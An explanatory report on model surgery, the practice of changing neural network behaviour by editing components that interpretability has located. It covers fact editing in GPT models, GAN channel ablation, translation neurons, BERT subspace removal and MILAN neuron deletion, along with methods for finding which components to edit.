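# Model surgery: changing a neural network's behaviour by editing components that interpretability has identified

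## What does it mean to edit a model's components?

Model surgery changes a trained neural network's behaviour by editing some of its parts instead of training the whole network on new examples. A researcher looks for the parts that produce one behaviour, such as a wrong fact, a habit of long-winded answers or an unwanted object in generated pictures, and changes them directly, hoping to leave the rest alone. The practice grew out of interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. It is appealing because retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new faults. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that repairing only the faulty components would be cheap, but adds that such repairs are "not yet fully practical".

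Some papers in the field use "surgery" in a different sense from this report. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) uses it for moving trained weights into a changed architecture. This let OpenAI keep training OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, through 20 major changes in ten months. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for general manipulation of model files, such as merging two models or pruning one.

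### Weights, activations and components

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, whether a picture or a piece of text, becomes a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into another list, until the last layer gives an output such as a label or the next word. The simplest kind of layer computes

y = Wx + b

where x is the list coming in, y is the list going out, W is a grid of numbers (a matrix) and b is a list of constants, the bias. The numbers in W and b are weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers in x and y are activations. They exist only while the network runs, and they differ from one input to the next. Between layers of this kind sits some non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero.

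A large model has billions of parameters. In most architectures, the prediction for a single input depends on every parameter, as Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks*, so a change that corrects one prediction can spoil others. Surgery can only work if some parts of the model matter far more than the rest for a given behaviour. A component is one of these parts that a researcher can single out and change.

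The coarse components of ResNet-18, the standard image classifier that Sinitsin and colleagues edited, are an initial convolutional layer, four chains of blocks and a final linear layer that scores the possible labels. These contain finer components. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. If one channel responds mainly to windows, for example, a researcher can switch it off and see how the network then handles windows.

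Most language models use a different design, the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes its parts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers twice, first from an attention block and then from a feed-forward block. Because the blocks only add, one can calculate how much each block contributed to the final list. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which copies information to the current token from relevant earlier tokens. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each of its neurons has one set of weights that determines which pattern activates it and another that determines what it adds to the stream.

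Neurons and attention heads are often poor components to edit. A single neuron frequently responds to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of attention heads, while whole layers seem too coarse. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed mix of activations, such as 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another.

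Researchers therefore treat directions as components too, along with subspaces, which are small sets of directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds directions with separate functions inside a single attention head. Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

### The four steps

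To edit a model's components, a researcher first looks for ones that might cause the behaviour, tests whether they do, changes them, and then checks what else changed.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. If a probe can classify sentences as true or false from the activations at layer 10, that shows the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. A researcher who edits layer 10 on this evidence may change nothing. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations. To establish a cause, researchers have to alter the component and observe the effect on the output.

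In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located components involved in recalling facts before editing one. They gave a language model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They scrambled the activations for the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the clearest effect. They then rewrote the weights of one such block to insert a different fact, and tested the edited model on other subjects.

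That last check matters because an edit can do a lot of damage that doesn't show up in the target case. In an early experiment, Sinitsin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for a few more steps to make it assign a randomly chosen label to one test image at a time. The error rate over the whole test set changed by an average of 18.3 percentage points when they updated only the first chain of blocks, and by 5.3 points when they updated only the third.

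### Weight edits and inference-time interventions

A researcher can edit a model's stored weights or intervene on its activations at inference time. A weight edit changes the model file, so everyone who downloads that file gets the altered model, and it runs on ordinary software. Undoing the edit requires a copy of the original weights or a record of what changed. An inference-time intervention leaves the file unchanged and uses extra code to alter activations while the model runs. The operator can turn it off or weaken it between prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts this reversibility as one of the main advantages of inference-time intervention over fine-tuning.

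Changing a layer's output as the model runs and changing its weights are often interchangeable. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, 3 and 2 for some input, and we want to double the first. We can add a line of code that doubles it after the layer has run, or we can double the weights and the bias that produce it. Both methods give 6 and 2, and they agree for every other input as well.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, state the general rule. An intervention folds into a linear layer precisely when it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed list c. One line of algebra shows why this is enough:

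M(Wx + b) + c = (MW)x + (Mb + c)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with weights MW and bias Mb + c. These can be computed once and stored, and the extra code can then be deleted. If the activation comes from a non-linear function, there is no linear layer just before it, but the change can usually go into the next linear layer instead.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five language models to make their answers shorter. They recorded the models' activations on prompts that asked for brief answers and on prompts that elicited long ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a brevity direction. They then scaled up the component of each activation along that direction. This scaling is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so they could write it into the weights and run the edited models without extra code. When asked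 for a brief summary, the models averaged 107.8 tokens before the edit and 60.7 after it.

The simplest intervention adds the same vector to the activation every time. Glass and colleagues write that such an offset cannot be absorbed into weights, while *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats it as a change to the layer's bias. The two claims are compatible because the matrix W always maps a zero input to zero, so it cannot supply a constant, whereas the bias b can. If the layer has no bias term, the editor has to add one. The bias is a stored parameter, so adding or changing it counts as a weight edit.

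Some interventions cannot be converted at all. For example, "add this vector, but only when a probe detects flattery" is not affine because it depends on a condition. Zhu and Khalili prove a more precise result for methods that push an activation in whichever direction most raises a probe's score. When the score is a smooth function, the push is affine only if that function is a polynomial of degree two or less. Otherwise, the model has to recompute the push at every token, and no engineering can avoid this.

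The reverse conversion, from a weight edit to an activation change, is difficult because changing W shifts the layer's output by a different amount for each input. One fixed vector will not generally reproduce the effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between the two, which holds for small changes but may break down for large ones.

### Fine-tuning

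The standard way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further. Developers collect examples of the output they want and measure how far the model's output differs from them. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the difference, applies the changes and repeats. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the examples with a score from a second model, which has been trained to predict which answers people prefer.

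Full fine-tuning and RLHF do not require knowing where in the network a behaviour sits. This is convenient, but nothing confines the change to one behaviour. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, usually works on its target task, but Ostermann and colleagues describe it as prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. They say RLHF often changes behaviour broadly.

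Full fine-tuning is also expensive for a large model, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original matrix W and trains a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a result for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in which training 37.7 million numbers worked about as well as full fine-tuning, or slightly better, on the tasks tested. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, developers add BA to the stored weights, so the adapted model needs no more computation to run than the original.

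LoRA uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning, and it also changes the model differently. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews experiments in which LoRA kept a model closer to its earlier knowledge, while full fine-tuning fit the new data more tightly. LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update.

A LoRA correction and a surgical weight edit can look much the same on disk, since both may be low-rank additions to a matrix. (The edit that Meng and colleagues made has rank one.) In surgery, developers use evidence about the model's workings to choose what to alter, whereas in fine-tuning they leave that choice to gradient descent and at most set limits on it. The distinction is not absolute, since Meng and colleagues chose their layer on causal evidence but then ran an optimisation to work out what to write there. Fine-tuning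 is the obvious alternative to surgery, and Orgad and colleagues include it in their checklist for useful interpretability work, which requires a method to beat both prompting and fine-tuning without degrading the model's other capabilities.

### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Comparing the two requires a way to score an edit. Researchers mostly use three measures, and an edit by Meng and colleagues illustrates them. They changed GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, so that it would generate text in which the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

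Efficacy is whether the edit works on the target case. Given "Pierre Curie's area of work is", the model should now continue with "medicine".

Generalisation is whether the edit carries over to related cases, especially other wordings. The model should also complete a sentence that starts "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with something about medicine. After the surgical edit, it wrote about the invention of the first vaccine. After a constrained form of fine-tuning, it wrote about the discovery of radium, so the change had not carried over from the edited wording to this one.

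An edit is specific if it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The unedited model wrongly called Robert Millikan, another physicist, an astronomer, and an edit about Curie should not change that answer. The surgical edit preserved it, while two competing methods, which use a second network to predict the weight changes, made the model place Millikan in medicine along with Curie.

To get scores, Meng and colleagues made many such edits and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, first on the original prompt and then on paraphrases. For specificity they counted how often the old answer still won for neighbouring subjects, for whom it remained correct. These were their percentages for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

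| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Surgical edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The models are old and small by today's standards, but the middle row still shows why one measure isn't enough. Fine-tuning had perfect efficacy, but it also ruined the answers for most of the neighbours.

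The result of a specificity test depends heavily on which unrelated cases the tester picks. In an example from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), the edit concerns Superman's fictional universe and the specificity question is who hit the most home runs in baseball. Only a very imprecise edit would fail that test. When Meng and colleagues tested randomly chosen unrelated facts, every editing method scored between 23 and 25 per cent, and so did the unedited model.

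Efficacy scores can also overstate how well an edit works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which calls efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality", examined how earlier studies had tested factual edits. Those studies usually fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it responded, and cut the response off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. When Yang and colleagues let the edited models write their own answers to ordinary questions without cutting them off at that length, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier work.

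## Who did this first, and what did Hernandez and Andreas show?

No single paper introduced model surgery. The phrase "net surgery" was in use by 2016. In 2017 and 2018, two groups changed activations inside language models, one to control the tone of the text and the other to correct its grammar. In 2019, two more groups presented fuller versions of the idea at the same conference. Evan Hernandez and Jacob Andreas, both at MIT, published their paper in 2021, though one citation wrongly dates it to 2019. They study how language models store grammatical information, and in a final experiment they remove some of it.

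### Net surgery

Krishnan and Ramanan (2016), in *Tinkering Under the Hood*, wanted an image classifier to recognise things it hadn't been trained to recognise. They worked with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet had no general category for people, but AlexNet had developed neurons that responded to faces, presumably because faces often appear in pictures of helmets, French horns and suits. If someone could find such neurons and connect them, the network might detect people without any labelled examples.

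Each neuron in AlexNet's middle layers computes

a = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is a small patch of activations from the layer below, and w and b are the neuron's weights and bias. Krishnan and Ramanan collected the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly and plotted them as points on a flat map, whose two axes, v₁ and v₂, were the directions in which the patches varied most. For one neuron that responded to birds' heads, the heads facing left and the heads facing right fell in different parts of the map. A user could draw a line between them, and that line amounts to a new neuron. A point's coordinates on the map are c₁ = v₁ · x and c₂ = v₂ · x, so for a line with slope numbers α₁ and α₂ and offset β,

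α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + β = (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) · x + β

The right-hand side has the same form as w · x + b, so the user has produced weights and a bias by drawing, with no training.

The user then arranged several neurons into a template, which ran as extra layers on top of AlexNet. The template for people had a face, an upper body and a lower body, each with some room to move. On a set of outdoor photographs called Graz-02, it reached an average precision of 0.499, where 1 is perfect. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the person's true position by at least half. Two detectors trained on labelled examples reached 0.880 and 0.882. The bird neurons did well at the simpler job of telling which way a detected bird was facing. They were right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

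In one query, a user combined a neuron for stripes with a neuron for the fronts of cars, hoping to find striped cars. The new detector found one, but it also found zebras. Krishnan and Ramanan improved the results by subtracting the score of a neuron for animals' heads.

They built new layers from existing parts without changing AlexNet's own weights or classifications. Later researchers used the same kind of knowledge to change a network's existing behaviour.

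### A sentiment neuron and a grammar repair

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network solely to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each piece to the next. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict a review's sentiment from the hidden state and found that one unit carried almost all of the signal. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019), which retells the experiment, describes the unit's activations as having two clear peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

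To see whether the unit also controlled what the network wrote, Radford and his co-authors fixed it at 1 or −1 for every character while the network generated new reviews. With the unit at 1, the network praised a range of products, including trousers, replacement cords and a hammock. With the unit at −1, it complained that a package had arrived blank and called it "a waste of time and money". Samples like these are good evidence that the unit influences the text, but they don't show how often the setting fails. The case was also unusually easy because a single number happened to hold a property that people care about, and later experiments found few properties stored so neatly.

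A year later, in *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used an intervention to correct subject-verb agreement errors in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps and drops. English verbs agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between them. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that loses the information that "keys" is plural may write "is" instead of "are". The researchers trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from the LSTM's internal states whether the subject was singular or plural. In sentences that the model got wrong, the probes indicated when and where this information had become corrupted.

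Giulianelli and colleagues then used the agreement information to adjust the LSTM's states as it processed difficult sentences, and its accuracy rose by a large margin. This repair showed that the LSTM was using the states that the probes read, since changing them should not otherwise have improved its grammar.

### Translation neurons

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the approach to translation. They trained 18 small LSTM systems on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three systems for each language, and the other three only copied English. In each system, an encoder turned the English sentence into 500 activations per word, and a decoder turned those into the output.

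Their method of finding important neurons needed no labels. If several networks trained separately on different data each develop a neuron that rises and falls on the same words, that neuron probably does something useful. They therefore scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. To check the ranking, they set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

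Many of the top neurons tracked something simple, such as a word's position in the sentence. Others tracked grammar. One neuron in an English–Arabic system was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including "held", which has no "-ed" ending. It also responded weakly to nouns such as "videos", presumably because they end in "s" like a present-tense verb.

To change the tense of a translation, Bau and colleagues let the encoder read the whole English sentence, replaced the activations of a few neurons at the verb, and then ran the decoder as usual. They calculated the new value as

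α = µ₁ + β(µ₁ − µ₂)

The paper defines µ₁ as the neuron's average activation for the property being changed from, and µ₂ as its average for the property being changed to. β sets how far to move the activation. If a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.6 on present-tense ones, and the aim is to turn past into present, then µ₁ − µ₂ is −1.0. Setting β = −1 gives 0.6, the present-tense average, and β = −2 gives 1.6, which is well beyond it. If the two definitions are swapped, which may be what the researchers intended, β = 0 gives 0.6 and positive values overshoot. Either way, the formula moves the activation along the line through the two averages and allows values more extreme than the network would normally produce.

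Bau and colleagues counted an edit as successful when the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property. In the English–Spanish system, the best setting changed past to present 67 per cent of the time and lowered the BLEU score by 2 points. Changing number, from singular to plural or the reverse, worked at best 37 per cent of the time, and changing gender 21 per cent. Both results came from editing five neurons, and editing more did not help. They suspected that number and gender are spread more widely through the network than tense is.

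The example translations, which they admit to having cherry-picked, show the edits' effects more clearly than the percentages do. Unedited, the system translated "The interested parties" as *Las partes interesadas*. A small push on a number neuron gave *La parte interesada*, with the article and adjective correctly changed to match the singular noun. A larger push gave *Gran útil*, which is nonsense but still singular. For "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", increasing pushes on a tense neuron changed the Spanish verb from *apoyó* ("supported") to *apoyaba* ("was supporting") and then to *apoya* ("supports"). In Chinese, where verbs do not change with tense, the edit needed a very large value and made the system add the expression for an action in progress.

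Gender may have been hard to change mostly because of Spanish grammar rather than the neurons. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the system could only make "questions" masculine by replacing *cuestiones* with a different word, *temas*. The researchers were mainly interested in bias. At the time, Google Translate turned genderless Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", and they hoped that an operator who knew the right gender could set it. With a success rate of 21 per cent, the method was far from reliable enough for that.

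The success rate here measures efficacy. BLEU is only a rough proxy for specificity, because a loss of 2 points could mean slight damage to every sentence or serious damage to a few.

### Removing flaws from generated pictures

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the other paper from the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, comes closest to the full procedure of finding components, testing them, changing them and checking the result. Its lead author is David Bau, not Anthony Bau, who led the translation work. The paper studies generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network tries to tell those pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's pictures look convincing. The researchers took generators that produced pictures of churches, kitchens, bedrooms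 and other scenes, and asked whether particular channels were responsible for particular objects.

The researchers first measured how much the area where each channel was strongly active overlapped with each type of object. A separate network marked which pixels in each picture showed a table, a tree, a window and so on. The researchers then divided the area where the channel's activity and the object coincided by the total area that either covered. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and it was strongly active on tables of many shapes, colours and materials.

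Overlap is only a correlation, so they then intervened. They switched a set of channels off by setting them to zero, switched the same set on by setting them to a high constant, and compared the resulting pictures:

effect = (average amount of the object with the channels on) − (average amount with them off)

If trees fill 30 per cent of the tested locations with the channels on and 5 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.25, before an adjustment for how common trees are. Most objects depended on several channels at once, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each channel a weight between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find the weights with the largest effect, with a penalty for using more channels than necessary.

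The researchers used a simpler method to find the channels behind visual flaws. For each of the 512 channels in one layer, a person looked at the ten pictures that activated it most, out of a sample of 1,000, and flagged the channel if those pictures had obvious defects. Finding 20 such channels typically took about ten minutes. The researchers then set those 20 channels to zero and measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

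| | FID | Share of human judgements preferring the edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged channels set to zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random channels set to zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off 20 random channels as a control had no effect, which shows that the improvement came from choosing the right channels. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a later summary of the same work, gives different figures (an FID of 52.87 falling to 32.11, and a preference of 79.0 per cent), but the random channels made almost no difference there either.

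The researchers calculated the FID from 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the flagged channels, so the reported improvement is for the kind of picture those channels harm most. The improvement across all of the generator's output was presumably smaller.

They also tried choosing the channels without a human judge. They scored each channel by the FID of the pictures that activated it most and took the 20 worst. Ten of these were among the 20 that a person had flagged, and setting the 20 worst to zero also repaired the pictures.

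Some objects were much easier to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers' explanation is that the generator had learned which objects are optional in each kind of room. Chairs are essential to a conference room, and nearly all bedrooms have windows.

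Adding objects was similarly limited. Switching on the channels for doors added a door to the wall of a building, in a size and style that suited it, but added nothing in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues traced the edit through later layers and found that they amplified it near buildings and suppressed it elsewhere. The effect of editing one layer therefore depends on how later layers process the change.

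The repair sets the same 20 channels to zero for every picture, so an editor could make it permanent by zeroing the weights that the next layer applies to those channels.

### The citation

Andreas's publications page on MIT's website, *Papers*, has four entries for 2019: two on reinforcement learning guided by language, one on text generation, and one on measuring how far a network builds its representations out of reusable parts. Hernandez is not an author of any of them. The page has one paper by Hernandez and Andreas alone, *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which they presented at CoNLL, a conference on language learning by computers.

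The mix-up is understandable, because both 2019 papers came largely from MIT and by the end of 2021 Andreas had published with Anthony Bau and with David Bau. *GAN Dissection* or the translation paper is the right citation for the early edits, and the 2021 paper is the right one for the claim that a language model encodes grammatical information in small subspaces.

### How many dimensions does grammar need?

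Researchers had already used probes to show that a language model's activations contain a lot of information about grammar. Hernandez and Andreas asked how compactly the activations encode it. They studied two models, ELMo and BERT, which represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. ELMo, an LSTM that reads in both directions, uses 1,024 numbers per word in each layer. BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in hidden words, uses 768.

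They read off three properties. The first was a word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels such as "plural noun". The second was the type of grammatical relation between two linked words, such as the one between a verb and its object. The third and hardest was which word each word depends on.

For each property, they looked for the smallest subspace that holds it. They first fixed a number of dimensions, d. Then they trained two things together: a matrix that squeezes the 768 numbers (or 1,024) down to d, and a probe that predicts the label from those d numbers. Since the probe sees nothing else, its accuracy shows how much of the relevant information fits into d dimensions. They tried every d from 1 to 32 and then larger jumps, and kept the smallest one that satisfied

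best accuracy − accuracy with d dimensions ≤ 0.05

Hernandez and Andreas had to try each number of dimensions in turn because gradient descent cannot adjust that number directly. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier because they wanted it to fail only when the information was missing. A linear classifier might also fail when the information is present but encoded nonlinearly.

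A powerful probe brings a different danger, which is that it may simply memorise the answers. They therefore repeated each search with arbitrary labels. If the low numbers came from the probe's own cleverness, the arbitrary labels should have needed few dimensions too. These are the results for the fourth of BERT's 12 layers:

| Property | Real labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88% accuracy with 6 dimensions | 80% with 128 |
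| Type of relation | 90% with 5 | 38% with 256 |
| Which word depends on which | 77% with 13 | 79% with 10 |

In the first two rows, only the real labels fit into a tiny part of the 768 dimensions. The last row is an exception, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that its arbitrary version was too easy because it had only three different labels. In both models, part of speech and type of relation never needed more than 10 dimensions, and the dependency task needed between 11 and 21. In BERT, the number of dimensions needed for part of speech rose from 4 at the input to 10 at the last layer.

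Training had put the information there. In a version of BERT with random weights, a probe on the first layer needed 14 dimensions to identify part of speech and still did worse than a probe that used 5 dimensions of the trained model.

In many layers, though not all, the part-of-speech subspace contained another about half its size that was enough to distinguish kinds of verb, such as "walks" and "walked". The same was true of nouns.

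### Subspaces and neurons

Hernandez and Andreas tested whether the six dimensions were just six neurons, which an editor could switch off. They took a trained probe and removed neurons from its input one at a time, always choosing the neuron whose removal did the least harm. They could cut the 768 neurons to 512 without losing much accuracy on part of speech, but accuracy fell when they removed more. For the type of relation, some of the loss began immediately. By this test, the information in a few dimensions is spread over more than half of the neurons.

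The figure is an upper limit because, as Hernandez and Andreas acknowledge, removing neurons greedily, one at a time, can miss a smaller set that would have done as well. Even so, the contrast with the sentiment neuron is large, and it fits the trouble Anthony Bau and his colleagues had changing number and gender through five neurons. Anyone who wants to alter BERT's grammar has to work with directions instead of single neurons.

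### Removing nouns and verbs from BERT

None of this shows that BERT uses the subspaces, so Hernandez and Andreas tested that by removing them. They found that the smallest subspace of BERT's last layer that distinguishes kinds of verb has three dimensions, and the smallest that distinguishes kinds of noun has four. They then removed one or the other by projection, which subtracts the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Each edit removed less than 1 per cent of the dimensions in one layer, for one word.

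The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". The verb must agree with "author", but the nearer noun, "senators", could lead BERT to predict the wrong form. They hid either the subject or the verb, removed a subspace from the activation at that position, and had BERT's unchanged output step predict the hidden word. They then measured how much higher it scored the right form, such as "author", than the wrong one, "authors".

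Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the right subject and had little effect on its choice of verb. Removing the verb subspace did the reverse. This is the paper's best evidence that each subspace mattered for its own prediction, because if any small removal disrupted BERT, both edits would have damaged both predictions.

They also checked whether BERT still knew that a noun belongs in the subject's place and a verb in the verb's. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with an existing technique called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which keeps removing directions until no linear classifier can read the property at all. The table gives the total probability that BERT placed on words of the right kind:

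| | Any noun, in the subject's place | Any verb, in the verb's place |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Verb subspace removed (3 dimensions) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Noun subspace removed (4 dimensions) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| All linear verb information removed (INLP) | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| All linear noun information removed (INLP) | 0.74 | 0.53 |

After the small removals, BERT was worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but still nearly as likely as before to put a verb there. INLP, by contrast, cut the probability of any verb from 0.54 to 0.38, so BERT had partly lost the difference between verbs and other words. This is a reason for someone editing a model to remove the smallest subspace that produces the intended change, even if traces of the information remain elsewhere.

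The experiment is a limited demonstration of model surgery. Hernandez and Andreas changed BERT's activations while it ran, not its weights. They could have folded the projection into the next layer's weights, but had no reason to. Their edits removed an ability and did not repair one. They used only three sets of 13 test sentences, each sentence in four variants, all built on a handful of patterns. Because they edited only the last layer, the result shows that BERT's output step relies on the subspaces but gives little evidence about how earlier layers use them. They also did not compare their edits with fine-tuning, so the paper offers no evidence that editing a subspace changes a model's behaviour better than further training does.

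### Deleting text neurons from a classifier

Hernandez and Andreas came closer to model surgery the following year with *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), written with four co-authors, including David Bau. The paper introduces MILAN, a system that generates a short description of what each neuron in an image network responds to. MILAN can produce phrases that nobody listed in advance, whereas *GAN Dissection* could only label a channel with an object from a fixed list.

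For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 pictures that activate it most and highlights the regions responsible. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what those regions share. The team had trained it on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons in seven networks. MILAN ranks the proposals by

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would give description d to the set of regions E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would give it to any neuron at all. The subtraction penalises phrases that fit almost everything, and λ, which they set at 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. The descriptions matched those of human annotators better than descriptions from earlier methods did, but some were plainly wrong. For example, MILAN described a neuron that responded to brass instruments as a detector of noodle dishes.

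For the editing experiment, the team first built a classifier with a known fault. They took ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 training pictures each and wrote the correct category name in the corner of half of the pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on this set learned to use both the captions and the objects to classify pictures. When the team tested it on pictures with a random and usually wrong name in the corner, it scored 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without misleading text.

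MILAN described 1,024 of the classifier's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The team removed each of these 300 neurons individually to measure how much the classifier's accuracy on ordinary validation pictures depended on it. They then deleted them cumulatively, starting with the least important. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 4.9 points to 63.7 per cent, closing a little under half of the gap. When they ignored the descriptions and ranked all the neurons in the same way, the gain was less than 1 point, so the improvement depended on knowing which neurons responded to text.

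The 4.9-point figure is somewhat generous, because the team used the misleading test pictures to decide when to stop deleting neurons. A developer may not know what misleading pictures the model will be given. If the team had used only the validation pictures to decide, they would have deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points, just over a quarter of the gap. Most of the 300 text neurons stayed in place either way, and the classifier still relied on text to some extent.

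Unlike the BERT experiment, this one corrected a fault, and it did so by deleting components that interpretability had identified. However, the fault was artificial and the classifier was small. The team compared its method with other ways of choosing neurons to delete, but did not test whether a little further training on pictures without captions would have worked better.

In 2023, Hernandez and Andreas returned to language models with Belinda Li. Their method, REMEDI, learns to translate a written statement about a person or thing into a vector. Adding the vector to the model's activations for that person or thing makes the model write as if the statement were true. Like the BERT experiment, REMEDI intervenes at inference time, but it adds information instead of removing it.

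## How are the components to edit found?

In most searches, researchers score every neuron, head or direction by how closely its activity correlates with the behaviour, then intervene on the best candidates and observe the output. The scoring takes little compute, but it often picks components that the network doesn't use for that behaviour. Intervening on a component tests whether the network uses it, though some interventions produce effects that the network would never produce on its own.

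### Why correlation is weak evidence

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that makes the problem easy to see. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations and combines them:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output is always x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁ or h₃, so a correlation score ranks the two equally. But h₁ has a weight of zero, so editing it does not change the output. Correlation also misses h₂, because h₂ never varies, even though changing it would move the output twice as far as the same change to h₃.

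Two neurons often fire together because both respond to the same earlier signal, even if neither affects the other. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, met this problem while tracing which neurons in a small language model drive a later one. One score measured how much each earlier neuron writes into the later neuron's input, and another measured only whether the two neurons read similar inputs. Both predicted about equally well which words activate the later neuron. But when Oskin deleted 24 randomly chosen earlier neurons, only the first score tracked the effect on the later neuron.

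Probes also find only the properties that someone thought to label. The 2019 translation study needed no labels because it looked for neurons that recur across separately trained networks, but that method misses anything that only one network learned.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what the model can no longer do. The next layer still takes the component's output as input, so the researcher has to replace it with another value. *GAN Dissection* used zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also lists the component's average activation, a random value and a value from a different input. Zero can be a bad choice for a neuron whose activation is normally near 5, because the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the lost information.

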